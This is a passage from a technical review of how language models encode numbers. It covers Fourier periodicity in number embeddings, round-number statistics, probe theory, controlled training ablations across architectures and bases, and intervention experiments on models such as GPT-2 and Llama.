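This also explains why the circle survives. The pattern spreads across all the seasonal words in the vocabulary, while only 12 × 12 = 144 of the 625 million entries were erased. Vectors of 1,000 numbers keep the large pattern but can't reproduce such a small gap in it, though vectors as long as the vocabulary could.

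In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The authors chose the seasonal words by their association with the month vectors, using the known order of the months, so this test is less convincing than the one on the full table, which needed no such selection.

Number tokens could get their order in the same way if many words tend to appear with numbers of a particular size. For example, "teenager" fits ages from 13 to 19, and "Fahrenheit" fits the temperatures that people usually report. Two numbers that appear with the same words would then get similar vectors even if they never appeared together. Training runs with isolated numbers can test this possibility.

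### Years are not plain integers

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of a sequence with two ends, but they didn't test plain integers. Their experiments covered months, calendar dates, years and US states. They used number words only as the non-seasonal comparison above. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry and tested months, musical chords and stars. They note that many families of words will lack the symmetry the theory requires.

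Integers may well be one of those families. The years 1947 and 1957 play similar roles in text, but 50 and 57 don't, because people use 50 as a round number. Small numbers are also far more common than large ones, and a difference of one matters more between 2 and 3 than between 802 and 803. If association depended on the ratio of two numbers instead of their difference, the theory would still apply with the logarithm of each number as its position, and the result would be a curve with logarithmic spacing, as Wennberg and Henter suggested for ALBERT. None of these studies measured whether the co-occurrence of integers depends on their ratio.

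Even if it did, associations that fall off smoothly with distance would produce value order but no spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, because their Fourier power also falls off smoothly towards shorter periods.

### Round numbers and the frequency spectrum

A much simpler statistic does have those spikes, namely the raw frequency of each number in the web text that Fu and colleagues counted.

The likely cause is that people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023, *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*) analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that small numbers were more frequent than large ones, and round numbers more frequent than others. Jansen and Pollmann (2001, *On Round Numbers*) had found the same two patterns in Dutch, English, German and French. They linked roundness to three arithmetical properties they called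 10-ness, 2-ness and 5-ness.

Suppose that, out of the numbers from 0 to 999, every multiple of ten occurs 8 times in a text, every other multiple of five 3 times, every other even number twice, and the rest once. The frequencies then repeat every ten numbers:

8, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1

The Fourier transform of this sequence has the following power:

| Period | Power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 160 |
| 5 | 640 |
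| 3.33 | 160 |
| 2.5 | 640 |
| 2 | 810 |

All other periods have zero power, apart from the constant average. The extra multiples of ten contribute equally to all five periods. The extra multiples of five add to periods 5 and 2.5, and the extra even numbers add to period 2. Real frequencies are less regular, but a preference for round numbers is enough to produce spikes.

Jansen and Pollmann also needed "2½-ness" to predict frequencies across all contexts, and Zhou and colleagues found a spike at period 2.5 in GPT-2. The two findings share the number 2.5 partly by coincidence, since a spike at period 2.5 can occur even if numbers such as 25 and 250 aren't especially common.

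Frequency can also affect the vectors, even though PMI divides it out. If people used every number in exactly the same contexts, all the numbers would have the same row in the PMI table, however common each one was. But a language model also has to predict that "10" is more likely than "13" in the same sentence. Its output vectors can encode this as a difference along some direction, and positions along that direction will spike at the same numbers as the frequencies.

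Round numbers also appear in different contexts from other numbers. Jansen and Pollmann define roundness by how often a number appears in an expression of approximation. In *Rounding and magnitude*, Winter, Woodin and Lorson give the example that "There were 200 people at the meeting" is acceptable if the true count was 197 or 204, and they found that this tolerance grows with the size of the number. Multiples of ten should therefore have similar rows in a PMI table, which would help explain why they stand apart from other numbers in both GPT-2 and ALBERT.

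### Why a spike doesn't make remainders readable

Frequencies have spikes at 10, but they predict a number's last digit poorly. In the invented example, 1, 3, 7 and 9 all have the same frequency, so even the best classifier would get only four in ten last digits right. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the real frequencies, and the probes did no better than chance for any divisor tested.

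Fu and colleagues proved a theorem about the relation between spikes and readable remainders. Let there be N numbers, with N a multiple of T, and let μ_r be the average vector of all the numbers that leave remainder r when divided by T. A wave that repeats every T numbers has the same value at every member of such a class. Its Fourier sum can therefore be grouped by remainder:

F = (√N / T) Σ μ_r · exp(−2πi ℓr/T)

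The sum runs over the T remainders, and ℓ runs from 1 to T − 1 to cover the periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on. Adding up the squared lengths of all these F's gives Φ, the total power at those periods, and

Φ / N = the average squared distance of the μ_r from the overall mean

If Φ is zero, all the class averages must be the same, and logistic regression, the kind of probe that Fu and colleagues used, can do no better than chance. Periodic power is therefore necessary, which is one half of the theorem. With all its weights at zero, the probe gives every remainder the same probability. The slope of its error at that point depends only on the differences between the class averages and the overall mean, which are zero. Because the error function is convex, this flat point is also its minimum, so fitting the probe cannot improve on it.

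This limit holds for a fitted logistic regression, but the paper states it for every linear probe, which is slightly too broad. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-dimensional vectors −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even numbers and the odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. But the rule "negative means even" still classifies four of the six numbers correctly (0, 1, 2 and 3). The theorem also requires T to divide N, so for the numbers from 0 to 999 it applies exactly when T is 2, 4, 5, 8 or 10, and only approximately when T is 3, 7 or 9.

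The other half of the theorem shows that power at the right periods isn't sufficient. Fu and colleagues use one-dimensional vectors of the form

e(n) = A (n mod T) + B ⌊n/T⌋

The first term depends on the remainder, and the second rises by B after every T numbers. With T = 5, A = 2 and B = 0.1, the numbers from 0 to 24 form five tight groups near 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, one for each remainder, and a linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly.

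If B is 9, the numbers 0 to 4 are at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the numbers 5 to 9 are at 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17, and so on. The class averages are still 2 apart, so Φ hasn't changed. But along the line, the remainders now run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, five times over. A linear classifier with five classes can divide a line into at most five stretches and give each one a single label. Within every complete run of five numbers in a stretch, only one can have the right label. The four boundaries between stretches can add at most one correct answer each, so the highest possible accuracy is

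(25/5 + 4) / 25 = 9/25 = 36%

Guessing would give 20%. With T = 10 and 1,000 numbers, the same argument gives a limit of 10.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

This construction shows more clearly that high power isn't enough than that a tall spike isn't enough. With A = 1 and B = 5, e(n) is just n, whose smooth spectrum has some power at period 5 but no spike there. With A = 2 and B = 9, the power at period 5 is only about 1.2 times the surrounding trend, and if B is above 10, there is a dip instead of a peak. The frequencies of round numbers are a clearer example of tall spikes without readable last digits.

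In vectors with many coordinates, the result depends on where the other variation lies. On a helix, the circle that carries the last digit is at right angles to the line that carries size, so a probe can ignore the line. If both were in the same direction, the differences in size would swamp the last digit. Fu and colleagues express this as a ratio λ, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes, measured in the direction where the ratio is highest:

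Φ / [N (T − 1) s_max] ≤ λ ≤ Φ / (N s_min)

Here s_max and s_min are the within-class variances in the widest and narrowest directions. When they differ greatly, the same Φ can occur with classes that separate well or with classes that overlap almost completely. A Fourier spectrum can't distinguish the two cases because it sums power over all coordinates and discards the directions.

### Statistics that come from quantities

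These results show that text statistics can produce much of the structure in number vectors, but the structure may still be related to quantity. In *Numbers in context*, Woodin and Winter classified 3,600 numbers by how people used them. Of these, 83.4% expressed quantities, 11.8% gave a position in a sequence, and 4.8% were labels, such as the number on a player's shirt. The statistics of number tokens therefore come mostly from people counting and measuring things.

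In the latent-variable model, words for winter occur together because winter is a real season, and the vectors reflect the order of the seasons as a result. If magnitude plays the same role for numbers, a model learns about quantity through co-occurrence, so the two explanations are compatible. How much a model can learn this way depends on the text. Storan and colleagues found that four stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 tokens, contained enough information to place stars roughly where they are in the sky. They had selected these guides because star names in them co-occurred partly according to position. In the 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position, mainly because star names there usually had other meanings.

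Text statistics can carry information about both notation and quantity, and some of the structure reflects notation more. A number's last digit depends on the base it is written in, but 42 lies between 41 and 43 in any notation. People who counted in twelves would probably round to multiples of twelve, so their texts would have spikes at different periods even if they described the same world.

Researchers still disagree about whether learning to calculate adds anything that these statistics alone would not produce. One possible example is that probes could read remainders on division by 7 from DeepSeek-V3. Neither rounding nor a smooth fall-off with distance would make these remainders readable, but text statistics might still explain them because people count days in sevens.

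## Controlled training: which signals produce which structure

Published language models differ in training text, design and size all at once, so comparing them can't show which factor shapes their number vectors. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a series of small models from scratch and changed one factor at a time.

### The model trained on ordinary text

Most of these models have a little over 300 million parameters, of which 131 million are in the embedding table. They are trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. They use the Llama 3 tokenizer and the same embedding table for input and output.

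A Transformer trained on the unaltered text develops Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes read a number's last digit from the model's vectors with a κ of 85.4%. For remainders on division, κ is 96.1% for 2, 63.5% for 5, 34.9% for 4, and near chance for 3, 7 and 9. GPT-2 scored 99.9% for the last digit with less than half as many parameters, so this model's lower score is not due to its size.

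The score for 5 looks too low compared with the last-digit probe's result. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, so the last-digit probe's answers would give a κ of at least 84% on that task. But the probe for division by 5 has to give each remainder a single linear score. Numbers ending in 2 and 7 leave the same remainder but lie on opposite sides of a circle with period 10, so no single linear score can pick out both.

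### Removing information from the text

Fu and colleagues then removed different kinds of information. In the sentence "Aged 42, she moved to Leeds in 1998", for example, the number tokens are "42", "199" and "8".

- **Isolation** divides each sequence into segments with at most k number tokens, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens in its own segment. With k = 1, "42" keeps some of the words around it but has no contact with "199". The rule also cuts "199" off from "8".
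- **Short context** divides the text into separate windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens. In a window of two, the model can learn only which token tends to follow which.
- **Swapping** leaves the words in place but replaces the number tokens with a run of consecutive number tokens from other documents. The new numbers still follow one another naturally, but they have nothing to do with the words.
- **Redrawing** replaces every number token with a random one, chosen in proportion to its frequency. "42" remains as common as before, but its surroundings no longer carry any information about it.

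| Change | κ for the last digit | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| Isolation, k = 8 | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Isolation, k = 2 | 53.0% | 57.7% |
| Isolation, k = 1 | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Swapping | 28.8% | 35.9% |
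| Redrawing | about 0% | about 10% |

Redrawing the numbers preserves how often each one occurs but removes all other information that could distinguish them. Probes then predict the last digit no better than chance, so the last-digit information they otherwise recover must come from the contexts in which numbers appear.

A number token's context consists of words and other numbers. Isolation with k = 1 keeps the link to words and removes the other numbers, while swapping does roughly the reverse. Both leave κ well above chance and well below 85.4%, so the model learns from both sources. Words look like the stronger source, since κ is 45.0% with isolation and 28.8% with swapping. But the comparison is confounded, because swapping also adds noise by putting numbers into sentences where they make no sense. It can also damage the link between numbers. For example, if the borrowed run contains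 1998, tokenized as "199" and "8", the two tokens may end up in different sentences.

The k = 1 model never receives two number tokens together, so it can't learn from worked sums. Yet a probe can recover half of the last digits from its vectors, and κ for even and odd numbers is still 85.9%. Karkada and colleagues had shown that months can get their order from seasonal words alone, and number vectors can evidently gain structure in a similar way, without arithmetic. The run measured remainders, though, so it doesn't show whether value order would also appear when number tokens never occur together.

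It is less obvious how words could reveal a number's last digit, but English ordinals may be one source. "Nd" follows 22, 32 and 42, while "rd" follows 23, 33 and 43, and even a model with a two-token window can learn this pattern. None of the runs tested particular phrases, and ordinals can't fully explain the effect because every number ending in 4 to 9 takes "th".

κ rises steadily with wider context, from 40.6% with two tokens to 72.0% with 64. Letting eight number tokens share a segment instead of one also raises κ, from 45.0% to 77.2%, but it lengthens the text each token can draw on, so the extra numbers may not account for all of the gain.

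### Why the spikes survive every change

The Fourier spikes hardly differ between these models. Even the model trained on redrawn numbers has them, and the numbers in its text differ only in frequency, so frequency alone is enough to produce spikes. The experiments compare the vectors only after training, so any account of how frequency affects them during training is an inference.

The most likely route is through prediction, because a direction in the output vectors that makes round numbers more probable would have the same spikes as the numbers' frequencies. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that output vectors encode the logarithm of a token's probability along a common direction, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. The models here have tied tables, which Lopardo and colleagues found are shaped mainly by prediction.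 In their OLMo-1B models, vectors in both the output table and the tied table get longer as tokens become more common, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and then get shorter.

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) gives this account some support. Quigley trained GloVe word vectors on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on shuffled copies of the same text. After shuffling, how often two words occur together depends only on how common each word is. The participation ratio, a rough count of the directions that carry most of the variance, fell from 97 on the original text to 2.3 on the shuffled text. Quigley suggests that the vectors trained on shuffled text lie along a curve ordered by frequency, which a plot could confirm.

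The collapse doesn't happen with every training method. Vectors from skip-gram, the method word2vec uses, spread over more directions after shuffling. One of those directions could still reflect frequency. Because methods differ in this way, the GloVe result may not carry over to a Transformer.

### Same text, different models

Fu and colleagues next kept the training text fixed and varied the model, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recent designs that carry a running summary of the text forward. They also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the model's weights. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, which is newer, updates each weight matrix as a whole, evening out the size of the update across the matrix's directions.

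| Model | κ for the last digit, Muon | κ for the last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

All six models have readable last digits, so attention is not necessary for this, and neither optimizer is consistently better. In the Muon runs, AdamW still trained the embedding table, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. Muon must therefore affect the number vectors indirectly, by changing the network that uses them.

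The exception is the LSTM, which also carries a running summary forward. A 12-layer LSTM trained with AdamW developed larger Fourier spikes than the Transformer, but probes reading remainders from its vectors stayed near chance for every divisor. Its spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies, so its vectors may hold little about numbers beyond how often each one appears. The theorem on spikes and readable remainders allows for this case, in which a model has the spikes but not the readable remainders. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its ratio of spread between last-digit groups to spread within them is about a hundred times smaller.

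Cutting the LSTM to four layers made no difference, so depth alone isn't the obstacle. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer by adding the layer's input to its output, raised κ from chance to 85% for even and odd numbers and to 39% for the last digit. The spread within the last-digit groups also became less lopsided, with the ratio of its size in the widest direction to that in the narrowest falling from 8,569 to 1,048.

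It is unclear why residual connections have this effect. The three successful designs all include them, but they also have at least 185 million parameters outside the embedding table, compared with 101 million in the LSTM. The LSTM also lacks their normalization layers, which keep the size of hidden states steady. Either difference might explain the remaining gap.

Two older methods fall in between. Word2vec, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, reached 29.3% for the last digit. PPMI, a table of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero, reached 27.1%. Both also have clear spikes. A Transformer restricted to one number per segment reached 45.0%, even though word2vec and PPMI can use pairs of numbers and it can't. One possible reason is that they usually ignore word order.

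The PPMI result also limits how much the theory of word vectors can explain. Co-occurrence counts alone make last digits partly readable, but a language model extracts much more from the same text.

### Learning from addition alone

Models can also acquire readable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from random starting values solely on sums of the form a + b = c, and scored them only on the answers. They trained each model on 3 billion tokens and ran each setting from two random starts with each optimizer.

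In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokenizer split them into as many as three tokens. Models trained on this version learned to add almost perfectly. They developed sharp spikes and a nearly perfect κ for 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers.

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. There are only about 500,000 such sums, and each appeared roughly 1,000 times in training. Here the result depended on the optimizer and the random start. The Muon models had spikes at periods unrelated to the decimal system, and κ stayed near chance. One AdamW model first memorised its training sums and began to solve new ones only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never solved new ones.

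A second kind of probe shows the same contrast. It projects the vectors onto a circle and fits a separate direction for each last digit. It correctly identified 84% of last digits from a model trained on nine-digit sums and 11% from one trained on three-digit sums.

### Why splitting numbers creates remainder problems

The sum 427,615 + 318,902 = 746,517 shows what changes when a number takes several tokens. The model has to produce "746" and "517" separately. The right-hand groups add up to 615 + 902 = 1,517, but no token stands for 1,517. The correct token is "517", the remainder on division by 1,000, and the extra 1 carries over to the left. In general, each group of the answer is

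c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1,000

where a_i and b_i are the matching groups in the two numbers and γ_i is the carry, either 0 or 1. The formula assumes that the groups line up, as they do when both numbers have six digits or both have nine.

The model must therefore treat 1,517 and 517 as the same. A wave whose period divides 1,000 makes this easy because it has the same value at both numbers. For example, a model that adds angles on a circle with period 10 gets the right last digit whether or not the sum has passed 1,000. A circle with period 7 would give the wrong answer once the sum passed 1,000, because 1,000 is not a multiple of 7.

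When every sum is below 1,000, the training examples are the same whether addition wraps at 1,000, at 1,111 or not at all, so they don't favour a period of 10 over one of 11.11.

Fu and colleagues also argue that wrapping at 1,000 pushes the vectors towards high power at the periods associated with 1,000, and therefore at 2, 5 and 10. The step from 1,000 to 2, 5 and 10 doesn't follow mathematically. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the total power associated with 1,000 includes every wave except the constant average, so any vectors that differ from one another have some of it, even if they have none at period 10. A single circle with period 1,000 could in principle identify every number, but neighbouring numbers would be only 0.36 degrees apart, so combining several faster waves is probably easier for a model.

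The nine-digit and three-digit models differ in more than their tokens, since one task has far more distinct sums than the other. A further experiment trained two models on the same task, six-digit addition. One used tokens of up to three digits, and the other had single tokens for most of the numbers. Only the model with split numbers developed the spikes and readable remainders. Vocabulary size may still confound the comparison, because single tokens for six-digit numbers require up to a million vectors, and each gets far less training than a vector for a three-digit group.

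### Other number bases

If the periods come from the way people write numbers, a different base should change them. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

The base-10 and base-15 models match the prediction. Even and odd numbers are not separable in base 15, where the last digit doesn't determine whether a number is even. For example, 15 and 30 are written as 10 and 20 in base 15, so an odd and an even number both end in 0.

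The base-16 model developed spikes at arbitrary periods, and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A decimal digit is determined by its remainders on division by 2 and 5. An odd digit that leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, for example, must be 7. Adding last digits therefore splits into two smaller, independent problems. The same split works for base 15, with 3 and 5, but not for base 16, because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and can't be written as a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor.

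This explanation fits all three bases, but it fits poorly with the argument about wrapping. Base-16 addition wraps around at a power of 16, and a wave with period 2 survives this wrapping as well as it survives wrapping at 1,000. If splitting numbers were enough to produce readable remainders, a probe should at least have been able to tell even from odd in base 16. Splitting seems to help only when the base also has suitable factors, but three bases are too few to establish this rule.

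### Other operations

The kind of calculation also affects which structure forms. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) trained very small Transformers on nested expressions built from operations such as the maximum of 3 and 7. Each number had its own token, and sums and products were taken modulo a chosen number.

Training on multiplication modulo 42 grouped the number vectors by the numbers' remainders on division by 2, 3 and 6, which all divide 42. Training with the prime modulus 43 produced no such groups. Both and colleagues suggest that a model exploits the uneven distribution of answers. A product modulo 42 is even unless both factors are odd, so a model can do better than guessing by learning only to predict whether the answer is even. Answers modulo a prime are almost uniformly distributed, so a model can't gain a similar advantage.

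Training on maximums and medians arranged the number vectors in order of size, consistent with Hindupur and colleagues' model of the running maximum. When the researchers scrambled the addition table modulo 26, giving each pair of numbers an arbitrary answer, the vectors showed no order and no division into even and odd.

Training on ordinary addition alone produced only weak structure, even though the answers wrapped around. This seems to conflict with the nine-digit result, where wrapping coincided with clear remainders. But Both and colleagues averaged the similarities between numbers over several models before looking for patterns. If the periods of the waves differed between models, as they did in the three-digit addition models of Fu and colleagues, averaging would have blurred the waves.

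### Why numbers separate from other tokens

These experiments test how numbers are arranged relative to each other, not why number tokens form a separate region. In every altered text, numbers still appear where the original had numbers. Redrawing can turn "Aged 42" into "Aged 615" but not "Aged blue", so whatever makes number tokens cluster as a category should remain.

A test of category clustering also has to break this link. Quigley did this by shuffling all the tokens in Wikipedia within blocks of 100 million, so numbers landed next to arbitrary words while every token kept its frequency. Quigley then sampled 20,000 of the 100,000 most common tokens and searched for clusters with HDBSCAN, which looks for unusually dense regions and labels everything outside them as noise. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can return no clusters.

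Skip-gram vectors trained on the intact text formed five clusters: years, three-digit numbers, Japanese names, Indian names and places, and biochemical terms. After shuffling, HDBSCAN labelled every token as noise. The years and three-digit numbers therefore cluster because of the contexts in which they appear. The maps of whole vocabularies left open whether number tokens cluster merely because they are common, but in these vectors, frequency alone produced no clusters.

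HDBSCAN's clusters depend on its settings, and even on intact text it placed only 808 of the 20,000 tokens in any cluster. GloVe vectors trained on the same text put numerals in one cluster with function words such as "the", so intact contexts don't guarantee a separate number region. Shuffling also removes all contexts at once, so it can't show which ones matter.

These are also word vectors, and a language model might behave differently. Papadimitriou found that words of similar frequency move closer together throughout training in Pythia and OLMo, so frequency may contribute to the number region in these models.

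For Transformers, the closest evidence comes from an invented language. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) assigned 250 meaningless tokens at random to five categories of 50. A token from M always came before one from N, and a token from P always came before one from Q. M and P tokens were made equally common, so only the tokens that followed distinguished them.

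The models learned to predict an N token after any M token, including in pairs absent from the training data. Wang and colleagues then created artificial tokens from points on the line between the average M vector and the average P vector. Within several hundred training steps, the models predicted N tokens after points nearer M and Q tokens after points nearer P. The categories had become regions of the embedding space that could not have come from spelling, meaning or frequency.

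The largest model lost these regions after very long training, as it memorised individual pairs. It trained repeatedly on a few thousand short sequences, whereas Fu and colleagues' models trained on their text only once, so the same loss is unlikely in them.

A direct test would combine the two approaches by training a Transformer on real text in which number tokens are swapped with random words of the same frequency, then checking whether the number region disappears.

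## Interventions: whether models use the structure

A probe can decode structure that the model doesn't use, because the probe and the model's next layer apply different weights to the same vector. In the helix, for example, one coordinate gives a number's size and two others give its last digit. A layer that only compares sizes can put zero weight on the last-digit coordinates, which would then have no effect on the output even though a probe could still decode them perfectly. Such structure can persist as a by-product of text statistics, or because it helps with predictions unrelated to arithmetic, for example by making round numbers more likely.

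Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern by changing the pattern and seeing how the answers change. The kind of mistake that results is more informative than a drop in accuracy alone, which almost any large change to a network's vectors would cause. If a model relies on a last-digit pattern, removing that pattern should produce wrong last digits but leave the rough size of the answer intact.

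### Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tried this on GPT-2-XL. They first fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a narrower task of 27,400 addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, so every answer was a single token. The fine-tuned model solved 99.74% of the problems in a separate test set.

Each of its 48 layers combines attention with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the hidden state. An output y changes the score of each possible answer n by the dot product of y with n's output vector. Plotted for the numbers from 0 to 520, these changes form a curve, which a Fourier transform splits into waves. The wave with period T has the size

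F(T) · y

where F(T) is the Fourier sum of the number vectors. The filter replaces y with the closest vector for which this product is 0 at every unwanted period. GPT-2 ties its tables, so the filter uses the same vectors whose spikes appear in the input embeddings.

Zhou and colleagues removed either the high frequencies, with periods of 10.4 or less, or the low frequencies, with longer periods. This left the following accuracies:

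| Filtered outputs | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The losses depend on more than how much the filter deletes. Removing the high frequencies from every MLP's output deletes about 420 of the output's 1,600 directions, but the loss is less than two percentage points.

When the MLP outputs lacked low frequencies, the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. For 15 + 93, such a model might answer 118 instead of 108, with the right last digit but the wrong size. When the attention outputs lacked high frequencies, the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum, while attention mainly determines its last digit.

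Errors that are multiples of ten are better evidence than small errors. If the model's scores had a single sharp peak at 108 and were flat everywhere else, deleting the short waves would flatten the peak and leave 107 and 109 at about 94% of its height, so small errors are likely however the model adds. But deleting the long waves would still leave 108 clearly the highest. The model's errors of 10, 50 and 100 after that deletion therefore show that the short waves in its scores mostly form a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

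A narrower test kept only one wave at a time. With only the wave of period 2, the model's answers were correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, about 3% of the answers were exactly right, and the rest were spread around the correct value in a bell curve.

These experiments are good evidence that the fine-tuned model handles size and last digit separately. They don't show that it calculates with smooth waves, because any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves with these periods. The filter also acts on the layers' outputs rather than on the input embeddings, so it can't show whether the layers derive the last digit from the waves in those embeddings.

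Other models make similar mistakes without any filtering. The share of errors that were multiples of ten was 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 10% if errors were random. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that these models also use Fourier features. But adding column by column and forgetting to carry a 1 produces the same kind of error.

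The importance of the waves also seems to differ between models. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) looked for directions in the hidden states that carry the result of a calculation. It tested them by replacing the values along these directions with values from another calculation and checking whether the model gave that calculation's answer. In Gemma 4 12B, replacing the values along sets of 22 directions produced the complete answer to the other calculation in 69% to 86% of trials. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's explanation is that newer models, which also process images, spread numerical information more widely. The tokenizer may also matter, since Gemma models have usually split numbers into single digits.

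### Transplanting an embedding table

Zhou and colleagues also tested the input embeddings more directly. They trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on the same addition problems from random starting weights, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. They then gave it the pretrained GPT-2's embedding table and kept that table fixed, with all other weights still starting at random. The model reached 100% accuracy and learned much faster. The result was the same in all five runs.

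The pretrained table clearly contains something useful for addition, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the waves. The transplanted number vectors are also roughly ordered by value, and those for multiples of ten stand apart from the rest. The table includes vectors for the words in the questions as well, and because GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, the transplant also gives the model a pretrained output matrix. Keeping the table fixed may also have helped, by preventing the model from adjusting the table's parameters, about 39 million in total, to memorise the training problems.

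Two further versions of the transplant would help separate these explanations. Shuffling the pretrained vectors among the numbers would keep the vectors but destroy their order and their waves. Removing only the waves with periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 would leave the order largely intact. If a model still reached 100% with those waves removed from its table, they could not explain the difference.

Models can also learn to add without these waves. A GPT-2-XL trained on the addition problems from random initial weights had no Fourier spikes but still reached 94.44% accuracy, and all its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct one. These errors are consistent with a model that estimates size well but has no separate way to determine the last digit. One of the models that Fu and colleagues trained only on three-digit sums learned to solve new sums, although probes could not recover last digits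 from its number vectors. OLMo 2 32B also adds accurately despite its irregular embeddings.

### Repairing four vectors

Zhou and colleagues replaced a whole table, whereas Kadlčík and colleagues changed only four of a model's vectors. Kadlčík's group had found only a correlation between badly decoded numbers and wrong answers, with shares from 0% to about 41%, so they tested whether correcting the vectors would also correct the arithmetic.

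In the smallest Llama 3 model, the sinusoidal probe decoded the vectors for 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted these four vectors step by step so that it would decode them correctly. They then tested the model on problems in which one of the four numbers was an input or the answer. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication.

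The repair removed about a quarter of the addition errors, so a number's position relative to the others seems to affect calculation. But even after the repair, the error rate for these four numbers was five times the 2.58% measured in the earlier, broader test, which used a somewhat different range of problems.

It is also unclear which part of the change helped. Fitting the vector for "4" to the general pattern probably moves it closer to the vectors for "3" and "5", which would improve value order as well as the waves. One useful control would move the four vectors the same distance in random directions, and another would adjust only their value order. Kadlčík and colleagues call the experiment's scale anecdotal.

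### Steering wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues applied the same idea to the results of calculations. They gave models prompts such as "The result of 12 plus 30 is" and trained a probe at each layer to read the correct result from the hidden state. Their probe is stricter than the earlier sinusoidal one because each feature must be a single sine wave, and training adjusts only the wave's frequency, starting point and height.

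In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe read the correct result more often when the model went on to answer correctly. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a model's accuracy may depend on how well it maintains the sinusoidal form. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because a hidden state that contains the right answer should lead to more correct outputs whether or not the answer is encoded sinusoidally.

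The probe also recovered the correct result from at least one layer in 56.8% of the subtractions and 26.3% of the multiplications that the model got wrong. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the model often reaches the correct result internally and then loses it. These shares may be too high, because they count any problem where the probe was right at a single layer. The hidden state also contains information about the two input numbers, so a probe trained on correct results may do part of the calculation itself.

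To test cause and effect, they built an artificial vector e(y) for each result y from 0 to 999, chosen so that the probes would read it as y. Where a model had given a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the right answer into its hidden state h:

α h + (1 − α) e(y)

This corrected up to 30% of the wrong multiplications and up to 42% of the wrong divisions. These figures are best cases, since Štefánik and colleagues chose the most effective α for each layer and operation. They also supplied the correct answers, so the experiment shows that later layers can sometimes turn an answer in this form into the right output, not that the models became better at arithmetic.

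Vectors built with the strict probe nearly always worked better than vectors built with the earlier, looser one. This is some evidence that the sine waves themselves matter, although the two probes also had different training settings. A stronger comparison would be to steer the model with the average hidden state from problems that have the right answer, which requires no assumption about waves.

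In another test, they deleted individual layers of Llama 3.2 3B at which correct readings often turned into incorrect ones. Deleting one layer raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, but deleting either of two others did not raise it. Since a layer does much more than alter waves, these results are only weak evidence about the waves' role.

### Does readable structure speed up learning?

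If a model can use the structure in its number vectors, a model with this structure should learn arithmetic faster than one without it. Fu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of their small Transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition. One had been trained on ordinary text, and the last digit of a number can be read from its vector. The other had been trained on randomly redrawn numbers, and its vectors have only the Fourier spikes. The model trained on ordinary text learned both tasks markedly faster.

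Both models had the spikes, so the spikes alone evidently don't give a model this advantage. But the models differ in much more than their readable remainders. A model trained on the redrawn text could not learn that 1998 comes after 1997, that larger numbers go with larger things, or that "199" and "8" can belong to the same number. Its later layers may even have learned to ignore which number a token stands for, because that information never helped with a prediction, and fine-tuning would then have to undo this.

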